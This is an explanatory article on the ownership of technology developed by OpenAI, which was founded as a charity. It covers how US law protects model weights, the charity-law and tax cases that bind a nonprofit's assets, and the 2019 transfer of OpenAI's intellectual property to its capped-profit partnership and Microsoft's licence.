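# Who should own the technology of an AI lab founded as a charity

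## What is there to own in a frontier AI model, and what is a charity-founded lab?

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders, among them Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted its technology to benefit all of humanity. A for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, now develops and sells that technology. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and held 26% of its shares when the present arrangement took effect in October 2025. Microsoft then held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Whether a company owned this way should hold technology that began in a charity depends partly on the law and partly on what the founders promised, and their earliest promise was loose.

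On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which draws on exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit. Altman thought they could arrange things so that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

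Somebody has to hold the technology on the world's behalf, because the world is not a legal person and cannot hold title to a computer file, sign a licence or sue a thief. Several arrangements could fit Altman's phrase about the technology "belonging to the world". The lab could publish everything and let anyone use it. It could keep everything private except what a nonprofit board decides is safe to release. Or a company could sell the technology and pass the profits to a nonprofit, which would spend them on the public. These arrangements differ in who can use the technology, who controls it and who gets the money.

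In November emails that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the lab would be a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. This did not settle who could use the lab's other technology or profit from it. Musk answered that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company beside a charity, would probably be better. The public announcement came in December.

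### What a lab makes, and which law protects it

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Its core is its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A lab also builds up other valuable assets around the weights, and their legal protection varies.

| What the lab has | What it consists of | Main protection in US law |
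|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Trade secrecy; copyright is doubtful |
| Code | Programs that train and run the model | Copyright and trade secrecy |
| Training methods | Model design, data mixtures, tuning procedures | Trade secrecy, sometimes patents |
| Training data | Text, images and other material, much of it other people's | Secrecy and contracts; at most a thin copyright in the selection |
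| Products | Chatbots, paid connections for developers, brand names | Contracts with users; trademarks for the names |
| Staff know-how | What employees have learned to do | Nobody owns it; employment and confidentiality contracts limit its use |

The weights matter most in this list, and copyright fits them badly. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives two reasons. First, copyright in the United States requires a human author. Under the US Copyright Office's guidance on AI-generated works, a person must have had creative control over the work and formed its expressive elements. The guidance compares a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the values of the weights. Second,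 copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights do little except turn inputs into outputs.

Copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, even though no programmer writes those digits by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different, because a compiler translates object code from a text that a programmer wrote, and weights have no such original. Their argument is persuasive, but courts have yet to test it, and a lab could argue that the many deliberate choices it made in shaping a model count as authorship. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, regard it as an open question whether choosing data, algorithms and parameters makes the trainers authors of the weights.

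A lab might claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. Henderson and Lemley also doubt this claim, because the United States has no separate right in databases and scraping whatever is available on the internet involves little creative selection. Copyright in the code does not help much either, since the software that runs a model is fairly simple and a rival can load the same weights with different software. A lab could even train a model to memorize text the lab owns, then claim that the weights contain a protected work. That argument would be awkward for a lab to make in court, because authors and publishers are using it against the labs.

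Those suits could leave outsiders with rights in the weights. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that an English court reached the opposite result that month for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that American courts have not yet faced the question. If a model contains such a copy, even copying the weights to another server could infringe copyright, unless a defence such as fair use applies.

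Labs therefore rely on secrecy. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A trade secret does not need a human author. An analyst on the legal news site Mondaq thinks frontier weights easily meet the definition. Patents are less attractive, even for the methods. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) gives three reasons: the patent office may publish an application after 18 months, examiners often reject software claims as abstract ideas, and an owner would struggle to detect infringement inside a rival's closed system.

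The same post quotes the federal definition of a trade secret's "owner", which covers anyone with rightful title to the secret *or a licence in it*. A lab and a partner that holds a licence can therefore both count as owners of the same weights.

Trade secret law protects a model only partly, because it permits reverse engineering. An outsider can send a model many queries and train a second model on the answers. The second model may become a working substitute even though its maker never saw the original weights. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) ranks this danger above the redistribution of leaked files as a challenge to ownership. Labs forbid such copying in their terms of use, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and some courts refuse to enforce terms that recreate a copyright where none exists. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer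 that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. Labs claim almost no rights in the outputs themselves. OpenAI, for example, assigned its users all its rights, "if any", in what ChatGPT produces.

Physical possession matters so much because weights are a file, and no court order can make a published file secret again. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a 2024 playbook from the research organization RAND with 167 measures for protecting weights, and describes chips that decrypt them only inside a sealed part of the processor. One company, Taalas, builds a model's weights permanently into the chip. A lab that rents its computers from a cloud provider depends on that provider's security as well as its own.

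Employees take their know-how with them when they leave a lab. Their personal skills, talents and abilities are not trade secrets, according to the commentary in the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states. California also refuses to enforce most clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor. Since labs replace their models every few months, the people who can train the next one may be worth more than ownership of the current one.

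### Five kinds of right

"Owning" a model can mean holding any of five rights, and different parties can hold them.

Title is legal ownership. Its holder can sell the technology, license it and sue over its misuse. A licence is permission to use the technology, but it does not oblige anyone to hand the technology over. A licence to run weights is useless by itself if they sit encrypted on someone else's servers. The licensee also needs access, a right to be given use of the technology. Control is the power to make decisions about the technology, such as whether to release or withdraw a model. Cash-flow rights are claims to a share of the money the technology earns.

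In an invented example, a charity trained the first version of a model called Heron, then transferred the weights and code to a company so that the company could raise money from investors. The company now has title. The charity owns 30% of the company's shares, appoints its directors and can block any release, and it has a contractual right to free use of Heron for medical research. A cloud provider supplied the computers in return for a ten-year licence to build Heron into its own products, a copy of the weights on its own servers, and a fifth of Heron's revenue.

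In a year when Heron brings in $1 billion and costs $600 million to run, the cloud provider takes its $200 million first. That leaves $200 million of profit. If the company pays all of it out, the charity receives $60 million and the investors $140 million. The charity gets six cents of every dollar Heron brings in, though only the charity can keep the next version off the market.

Suppose the charity's board decides Heron is dangerous and wants it withdrawn. The company complies, because the charity can replace its directors. The cloud provider has a licence and a copy of the file, and whether it must stop using them depends on the licence terms. If the parties did not foresee this case, the charity may be unable to make the provider stop. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the title to Heron, and the cloud provider still has its copy. The charity's shares are then probably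 worthless, its power to appoint directors applies to a company that no longer owns Heron, and its right of access has become a claim against a bankrupt company.

So "the company owns Heron" is accurate about legal title but misleading about nearly everything else. OpenAI's rights are split similarly, but the arrangement is more complicated because Microsoft is both a large shareholder and a licensee of the technology.

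### Charities and companies

A charity is an organization that exists for a public purpose and has no owners. The OpenAI nonprofit was formed as a Delaware corporation without shareholders. A charity's directors run it but cannot sell it. It may charge for its services, pay reasonable salaries and make a surplus, but it must spend the surplus on the purpose stated in its founding documents and may not distribute it to founders, directors or donors. The law also restricts what it may do with its property. Donors receive no shares in return for their gifts. Musk sued OpenAI as a donor in 2024, as Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported, and had no shares in the charity to vote or sell.

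An ordinary company has shareholders, who elect the directors, receive dividends when the directors declare them, and can sell their shares. If enough of them agree, they can also approve a change of purpose, such as from making chatbots to making shoes. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

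A charity cannot sell shares in itself, so it has to rely on gifts, loans and its own revenue, which makes frontier models hard to fund. It also cannot give its researchers the startup-like rewards Altman had in mind. But it can own shares in a company, and that company can sell shares to investors and grant them to staff. A charity-founded lab of OpenAI's kind combines a charity that started the work with a company that continues it using outside capital. The OpenAI nonprofit created such a company in 2019 with a capped-profit structure, which limited investors' returns and reserved anything above the limit for the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year, according to Fortune (2023).

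### OpenAI's main dates

OpenAI Group PBC is still privately held. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reported on 8 June 2026 that it had made a confidential filing with regulators, the first formal step towards a stock market listing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives the company's valuation at that point as $852 billion. In September it turned to private investors instead. They offered money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*.

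Demand was weaker than OpenAI had hoped. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported on 2 December that the company had cut the sum it sought from $30 billion to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had moved its expected listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027. Buyers in a listing would acquire shares in the company, not in the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shares in itself to sell.

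| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman proposes to Musk a lab whose technology "belongs to the world" | *OpenAI Email Archives* |
| December 2015 | The founders announce OpenAI, a nonprofit | OpenAI |
| 2018 | Musk leaves the board | Fortune |
| 2019 | The nonprofit creates a capped-profit company; Microsoft invests $1 billion | Fortune |
| 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Kitson |
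| November 2023 | The nonprofit's board votes to remove Altman, who returns within days | Metz and Ghaffary |
| Early 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI for breach of contract and of fiduciary duty | Metz and Ghaffary |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI announces its recapitalization, which replaces the capped-profit structure with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | OpenAI files confidentially for a stock market listing | Wheatley |
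| December 2026 | The listing is pending; OpenAI now expects it in the first half of 2027 | Kitson |

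## What does charity law require of technology that a charity develops?

A charity can own a model's weights, license them and sue anyone who steals them, just as a company can. But its directors have less freedom to decide what happens to the weights, because the law ties a charity's property to the purpose stated in its founding document. Delaware calls this document a certificate of incorporation, and California calls it articles of incorporation. Both states' laws matter for the OpenAI nonprofit, a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. The leading cases are about hospitals, a medical college and family foundations, so applying them to software requires some argument.

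### How a purpose binds property

A nonprofit corporation ran the Queen of Angels hospital in Los Angeles from 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, with options for another 20. The rent would be at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million a year later, and the board planned to spend much of it on free clinics for poor people elsewhere in the city. California's attorney general objected because a hospital charity would no longer run a hospital, not because the rent was too low.

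In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal agreed with the state's Attorney General. The court began with a rule from the California Supreme Court's *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953) that a corporation organized only for charity holds all its assets in a charitable trust, whether or not its donors attached conditions. In a charitable trust, someone holds property for a charitable purpose that courts can enforce.

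The judges then read the articles of incorporation, which gave the corporation a hospital's name, directed how to spend the revenue from running the hospital, and did not mention clinics. The corporation had also told donors and tax authorities that it was a hospital. The judges were willing to assume that the clinics would be a desirable use of the money, but this did not change their decision. The corporation could keep its assets only if it kept running the hospital; otherwise, they would go to successor charities.

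The California Supreme Court had already applied the same idea in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), which concerned a college that had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopathy is a branch of medicine that emphasizes muscles, bones and manual treatment. In 1961 most of the trustees voted to turn the college into a conventional medical school, and three trustees sued the other 23. The attorney general saw no reason to intervene because he thought the change would not harm the public interest. The justices called this test "clearly incorrect". A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. The case was at an early stage, so the justices decided only that the three trustees had a valid claim if the facts they alleged were true.

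If an AI lab's articles were equally specific and required the charity to run a public AI laboratory, the board could not lease the models to a company, close the laboratory and spend the rent on scholarships. Broader articles would give the board more discretion.

### Gifts in trust and general assets

In Delaware, by contrast, the form of a gift to a charitable corporation determines which body of law applies to it. A donor can give outright, on a condition, or in trust, as the judge in *Hanover St. Presbyterian Church v. Buckson* explained.

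The Delaware Supreme Court's *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963) is the main authority on outright gifts. William Donner had endowed a foundation without attaching conditions. After his death its members quarrelled, and the directors gave about 55% of its assets, roughly $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes. One of Donner's daughters argued that the directors were trustees and could not give the money to someone else. The court rejected her claim, holding that an outright gift creates no trust "in a technical sense". The corporation must use the money for the purposes in its certificate of incorporation, and ordinary corporate law governs how its directors decide. This foundation's purpose was to promote "the well-being of mankind", so its directors could choose among many uses for the money.

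In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the same court considered which rule applies when a charity's directors have a personal interest in a sale. The Kirby family's foundation had sold a large block of Alleghany shares back to the company, and all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock. Trust law almost forbids a trustee to make such a deal. Corporate law permits it if independent directors approve, or if the interested directors prove to a court that the price and their conduct were fair. The court applied the corporate rule and upheld the sale.

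However, they added a requirement that business directors do not face. Those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning outside the corporation's powers, even if independent directors approve it.

A lab's technology usually falls on the corporate side of this line. Donors give money rather than model weights. The charity spends that money on salaries and computers, and the weights its employees produce are a general asset of the charity. A donor who wants stronger rights has to show that the original money was given with restrictions.

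Musk gave the OpenAI nonprofit about $38 million and says in his federal lawsuit that he did so on two terms, that it would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had made a general gift. In a January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers applied California law, under which a gift creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for an institution's "general purposes." She found enough evidence on each side to leave the matter for trial. Even if Musk clearly won on this point, there would be no obvious way to say which part of a model his gifts paid for, since they made up about 29% of the $130.5 million that the nonprofit raised from donors.

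Restrictions can also stop being useful. Courts then have a power called *cy pres*, which Brody (2004) describes as an attempt to change the trust to what the donor would have wanted if he had foreseen the new circumstances. A court might consider changing a condition that a lab publish all its weights if publication turned out to be dangerous. A board's wish to raise more money would be a weaker reason for the change.

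### OpenAI's purpose, 2015 to 2025

The strength of the legal tie therefore depends heavily on wording, which OpenAI has changed several times. Gonzalez Rogers quotes the 2015 purpose in her order. The date of the main amendment comes from Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, AI experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring.

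| Date | Document | Purpose or mission |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | To fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence"; the technology will benefit the public; OpenAI will seek to open-source it "when applicable"; no private gain |
| 2018 | Charter, a statement of principles | AGI should benefit all of humanity; OpenAI will try to build it, but helping others to do so also fulfils the mission |
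| April 2020 | Amended certificate | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity"; no private gain |
| 2022 and 2023 | Tax returns | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2024 | Tax return, signed in November 2025 | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Open-sourcing a technology means publishing it so that anyone can use and modify it. The 2015 certificate described what should happen to OpenAI's own technology, but it did not quite promise to open-source it. The phrases "will seek to" and "when applicable" leave a board plenty of room to keep a model private, especially one it considers dangerous.

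The 2020 purpose concerns an outcome. It covers AGI whoever builds it, and its central phrase doesn't mention open source. This makes it looser in one way, since the OpenAI nonprofit could pursue it without making any technology. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the mission this way in 2019, in an interview quoted in the open letter: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The purpose is also more demanding, because *ensuring* an outcome is harder than funding research.

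The timing of the amendment may also matter, because Musk made his last payment in September 2020, so nearly all his money arrived while the 2015 wording was in force. Under the principle in *Holt*, a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them, and a board cannot change the purposes of earlier gifts simply by rewriting its articles. It is less certain whether the principle covers technology that the charity made with those gifts, and whether a Delaware court would follow it.

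OpenAI's 2024 tax return dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The change has limited legal force, because a tax return cannot amend a certificate of incorporation, and the certificate's central phrase had not contained the word since 2020. The *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* also still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's work. But the judges in *Queen of Angels* treated a charity's statements to tax authorities as evidence of its purpose, so the wording has some legal value. The mission statement also lost the phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return, and that change may matter more for ownership.

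Courts in the two states would also read these texts differently. According to a footnote in Not For Private Gain, Delaware judges keep to the plain meaning of a certificate unless it is ambiguous, while California judges will consider outside evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning it supports. In *Oberly*, an earlier head of the Kirby family had written a letter hoping that his descendants would manage the foundation. The letter had "no legal significance" because that hope was not in the certificate. Altman's 2015 email about technology that "belongs to the world" could also be given no weight in Delaware, but it would be more likely to count in California.

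Since October 2025 the for-profit company has also had a stated mission, which is the same as the Foundation's according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The same mission has different legal effects in a charity and in a company with shareholders.

### Private benefit

Federal tax law adds a second set of limits. A charity that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code pays no tax on most of its income, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, it must operate for charitable purposes. Tax law also bans distributing a surplus to insiders and requires that any benefit to other private parties be incidental to the charity's work.

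A charity may still buy computing power from a profitable company at a reasonable price, but private gain may not become a substantial purpose. In *Artist Promotional Group Exempt Status Denied* (2026), the IRS refused exemption to a group that helped musicians achieve commercial success in return for a royalty. In *Queen of Angels*, a state-law case, a hospital's board had agreed to pay $200 a month to every sister over 70 in a religious order, including those who had never worked at the hospital, to settle a $16 million claim that had no reasonable basis. The courts struck down the agreement, which the trial judge called a diversion of charitable assets.

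Giving software away does not guarantee a tax exemption. The IRS denied one to an open-source software organization because its work was not limited to charitable purposes or to people in need of charity, according to a summary published by Missouri Southern State University. A lab that publishes its weights gives them to banks and advertisers as well as schools, so it needs another reason to call publication charitable, which could be that it advances scientific research or education.

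The more investors profit from a business that a charity controls, the harder it is under the private-benefit rule to present the whole enterprise as charitable. One way to reduce the tax risk is to separate the charity from the business, but this also reduces the charity's power. OpenAI considered this in February 2022, when Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One objective, as quoted in the order in *Musk v. Altman*, was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

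Tax law also lets the assets serve any charitable purpose. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* explains that a Delaware charity's certificate must require any assets left at dissolution to go to another 501(c)(3) organization or to a government for public purposes. Under federal tax law, an AI charity that dissolved could therefore give its remaining assets to a food bank. State law is stricter, because Delaware courts treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes.

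### Public charity or private foundation?

Federal law divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities and private foundations. A charity is a private foundation unless it fits an exception, and one common exception covers charities that get enough of their support from the public, usually at least a third over five years. Congress placed tighter rules on private foundations in 1969, partly because it worried about wealthy families using them to control businesses.

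One of these rules limits business holdings. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the IRS guidance, gives the main figures. A private foundation generally may hold no more than 20% of a business's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders and major donors hold. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated outsider effectively controls the business, and a holding of up to 2% is always allowed. A foundation that exceeds the limit pays a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, then 200% if it still does not sell. The Kirby foundation had to part with its Alleghany shares because of this rule.

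The OpenAI Foundation reports on its tax return that it is not a private foundation, and the tax scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. After the October 2025 restructuring, some commentators suggested that it had become a private foundation. Their suspicion is understandable, because in 2024 the foundation received $4,433 in contributions and $686,838 in investment income.

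Much depends on her being right. The Foundation began with 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, which was six percentage points over the basic limit even if its insiders and major donors held no shares. Its stake was then worth about $130 billion, or $5 billion per point, so the excess would have been at least $30 billion. The 35% exception would probably not apply, because it requires an outsider to control the company, and the Foundation appoints the directors.

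A private foundation must also pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that the OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to, because it is a public charity. On a $130 billion stake, 5% would be $6.5 billion a year. The foundation made $7.6 million in grants in 2024.

Reclassification would therefore give the public far more money, and sooner, but the Foundation would have to sell part of the company it is supposed to hold to its mission. The holdings limit makes sense for a foundation that owns a department store, where control of the business does nothing for the charitable purpose, but it fits badly when the foundation is supposed to advance that purpose by controlling the business.

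### Blue Cross of California

The best-known conversion of a charitable business into a commercial one is that of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross at first offered nothing to charity. It argued that no conversion had taken place, since the nonprofit still existed and owned the other four-fifths.

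Consumer groups and state legislators objected that the business had effectively left charitable hands. The state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, had allowed the restructuring, but it came to agree and insisted that the public receive the value of the enterprise. In 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion, and two new charities, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment, received more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint stock. They sold the stock over the following years and still fund health programmes in California.

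The settlement succeeded if the aim is to preserve charitable wealth. The regulators got more than $3 billion after an opening offer of zero, and the money stayed in health. The settlement also fits the choice that the judges set out in *Queen of Angels*, because the old charity gave up the business and its assets passed to successors. But the regulators considered the obligation met once they had turned control into money, and nobody expected the new foundations to run WellPoint or decide how it treated its customers.

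### Can a fair price replace control?

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed something similar. Its business would become a public benefit corporation that ran its own affairs, and the OpenAI nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Would that satisfy the law if the shares were worth enough?

There is a respectable case that charity law would allow a charity to sell its technology at a fair price. Charities often sell property, and they may sell even to a company in which their directors own stock if the deal is fair. The directors in *Denckla*, by contrast, gave away more than half of a foundation for no payment. OpenAI's certificate does not require the charity to own a model, and its Charter treats the mission as fulfilled if others build beneficial AGI with OpenAI's help. A charity with tens of billions of dollars could pay for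 a lot of safety research and free access. And a lab that cannot raise capital may fall so far behind that control over it is worth little.

*Not For Private Gain* rejects this reasoning. It argues that the charity's purpose is to affect how AGI turns out, that nothing serves this purpose as directly as control of a leading AI company, and that "no amount of money" would advance it more. It also argues that OpenAI bound itself to a higher standard and cannot drop it under the pressure the standard was meant to resist, though it does not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. Finally, it relies on the founders' intentions. The evidence in Musk's case supports it on this point, since the founders had agreed that the foundation would own whatever the lab built and use it "for the good of the world".

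*Queen of Angels* helps the critics, because neither the rent nor the merit of the clinics could make up for the loss of the hospital. But the hospital appeared in that charity's name and throughout its articles, whereas the central phrase of OpenAI's certificate doesn't mention an AI lab. *Oberly* may help the critics more. The justices judged the price by what the shares were worth "in the Foundation's hands, not in Alleghany's hands". An investment portfolio's worth to a charity is financial, but control of an AI lab also gives a charity that wants AGI to go well the power to delay or withdraw a dangerous model. A buyer's bid based on future profits leaves out the value of that power.

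The claim that no sum could be enough is too strong, because it depends on facts about the industry that a court can't find in a certificate of incorporation. The power to stop a lab that is well ahead could be worth more than any endowment, but if five labs are equally advanced, stopping one may achieve little and the money might do more good. The value of that power also depends on whether the nonprofit can exercise it in practice. When the nonprofit's directors removed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days.

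Under *Oberly*, directors must both protect the charity's assets and advance its goals. A fair price can satisfy the first duty, but the second requires a credible plan for pursuing the charity's purpose after the sale. Suppose the charity behind Heron, the invented model from earlier, sells everything for a fair price of $10 billion. It can then fund AI research for the public on a large scale, if that is its purpose. But if its purpose is to ensure that powerful AI benefits everyone, its directors would have to explain how it can do so with the money but no say over the next Heron. On this reasoning, the 2020 amendment made a sale of control harder to defend than it would have been under the 2015 wording.

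OpenAI withdrew its proposal, so no court had to rule on it. In a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) denied any breach of charitable trust and wrote that the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation and be a large shareholder in it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the revised plan proceed in October after obtaining 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the same campaign.

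A charity's purpose binds only what the charity owns. If a company buys the weights for fair value in a proper sale, the purpose no longer binds the weights and instead binds the cash or shares the charity received. Nor does it bind a model that the company later trains with its investors' money, because the charity never owned that model.

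## How did rights in OpenAI's technology pass from the charity to companies?

At the end of 2018 the OpenAI nonprofit owned everything its staff had built. It then gave nearly all of this to a partnership it controlled. That partnership and its successors developed GPT-3, ChatGPT and later models, so the charity apparently never held title to the technology that made OpenAI famous.

### The charity at the end of 2018

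In 2016 the OpenAI nonprofit told the IRS that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said that it would regularly publish its research and share its software under open-source licences. The two statements are compatible, since an owner can let everyone use its code for free.

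By the end of 2018 the lab had 113 employees and was spending $51.5 million a year. Its researchers had trained a robot hand to handle objects and built a system that beat very good human players at the video game Dota 2. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a digest of the tax return for that year, shows $25.9 million of assets, mostly cash. Only $31,495 of this was intangible assets, such as software and patents.

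That figure does not measure what the technology was worth, because US accounting rules generally treat research as an expense in the year an organization pays for it. A model trained by the organization's own staff therefore hardly appears among its assets. In the same year, the nonprofit accepted a gift of intellectual property that it valued at $600,000, about 19 times the value of all the intangible assets on its books.

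### The transfer of 2019

OpenAI announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. The nonprofit transferred to the partnership all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed up to then. This account comes from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 order in which Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts of Musk's lawsuit, citing sworn testimony from OpenAI's corporate witness. She later dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Before that order, in October 2024, Fortune (2024) still listed which assets belonged to the nonprofit among the main unknowns.

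The order does not list the technology or contracts that moved, but the nonprofit's tax filings give some details. The book value of its property and equipment fell from $1.6 million at the end of 2018 to $159,000 a year later. Its liabilities fell from $23.8 million to $268,000, perhaps partly because the partnership took over its bills. It seems to have kept an office lease, because it reported rental income of $1 million in 2019 and $515,000 in 2020, while Musk was still paying for office space. For 2021, the nonprofit reported sharing facilities and other assets worth $3.6 million with the partnership.

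The testimony that all the employees moved is nearly right. The return OpenAI filed for 2020 lists 11 employees, several of whom split their week between the charity and the partnership. The charity's spending on pay and benefits had already fallen from $15.4 million in 2018 to about $616,000 in 2019. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's filings, shows total spending falling from $51.5 million to $3.3 million over the same period. Spending rose to $13 million in 2020, but $10 million of that was a single grant to UBI Charitable. In 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, the charity spent $1.3 million.

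OpenAI described the transfer to the IRS as a contribution of assets rather than a sale. A partner who contributes property to a partnership normally receives an interest in the partnership instead of cash, and Impala's *OpenAI Inc*, which reproduces text from a tax return, confirms that the nonprofit held such an interest. The 2020 return, as Siviq reproduces it, also lists conditions meant to protect the charity:

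- The nonprofit controlled the partnership through its general partner, the partner with power to run the business.
- The partnership agreement had to put the charity's purposes ahead of maximizing profit for the other partners.
- The partnership could not do anything that would endanger the charity's tax exemption.
- Contracts between the two had to be on arm's-length terms, or on terms better for the charity.

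The appraised value of the technology is harder to establish. Gonzalez Rogers's order does not give it, and she allowed the parties to keep many documents sealed. In the public version of its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) blacked out several passages about the restructuring of 2018 and 2019. The charity's balance sheet does not give the value either. At the end of 2020 it showed no intangible assets and no investments in related businesses, so any value the accountants gave the partnership interest must have been part of the $987,414 listed as "other assets".

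Some of the experts Fortune consulted thought the charity needed to receive a fair price for property it moved to its own subsidiary, even if the nonprofit continued to exist. In its letter to California's attorney general in May 2025, OpenAI emphasized that the for-profit business had been under the nonprofit since 2019. This would be a good answer if the nonprofit had owned the whole partnership, but investors and employees also received interests in it, and through them a claim on whatever the charity's technology earned.

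### How the capped-profit structure worked

OpenAI used a limited partnership to sell investors a share of the profits without giving them control. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners contribute money or property and share the profits but normally have no say in management. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's general partner, and investors and employees held limited partnership interests, each with a cap on its returns.

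This split the rights in OpenAI's technology three ways. The partnership held title, the nonprofit held control, and investors and employees received the first profits up to their caps. Any profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. In its announcement, of which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy, OpenAI described this as a way to raise capital while returning the excess to the mission. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founders who wrote the announcement, expected a successful OpenAI to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. But the nonprofit would have to wait a long time for its share, since OpenAI's witness put the total cap "north of $250 billion".

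The design protected the nonprofit's board from investors fairly well, because the partnership agreement allowed the board to sacrifice profit. Altman told Musk in March 2019 that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit".

This arrangement gave the board much less protection from its dependence on the partnership. The charity had net assets of $30.8 million at the end of 2019 and $18.6 million at the end of 2022. It no longer employed a research team or owned a laboratory, so it could not train a frontier model by itself if the partnership's staff or investors left. The charity could still give the business orders, but only the business had the resources to carry them out.

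In January 2023, OpenAI Global, LLC replaced the partnership as the vehicle for investors. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* describes the structure before the recapitalization as several interlocking organizations, with the charity's board at the top and, at the bottom, a for-profit LLC that held the intellectual property in the models.

### Microsoft's licence, 2019 to 2023

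Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI began in 2016, when it provided discounted computing power and OpenAI named it as a sponsor. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the new partnership and signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement. Under the agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and be the only supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the partnership. In return it received an exclusive licence to commercialize one model for one year, during which the model could not be open source.

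The OpenAI nonprofit signed this agreement alongside the partnership. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation still said it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". A board could argue that this wording allowed a year's delay for one model, especially if the delay secured funding for a supercomputer. The April 2020 amendment changed the wording so that the nonprofit would seek to "distribute" the technology instead.

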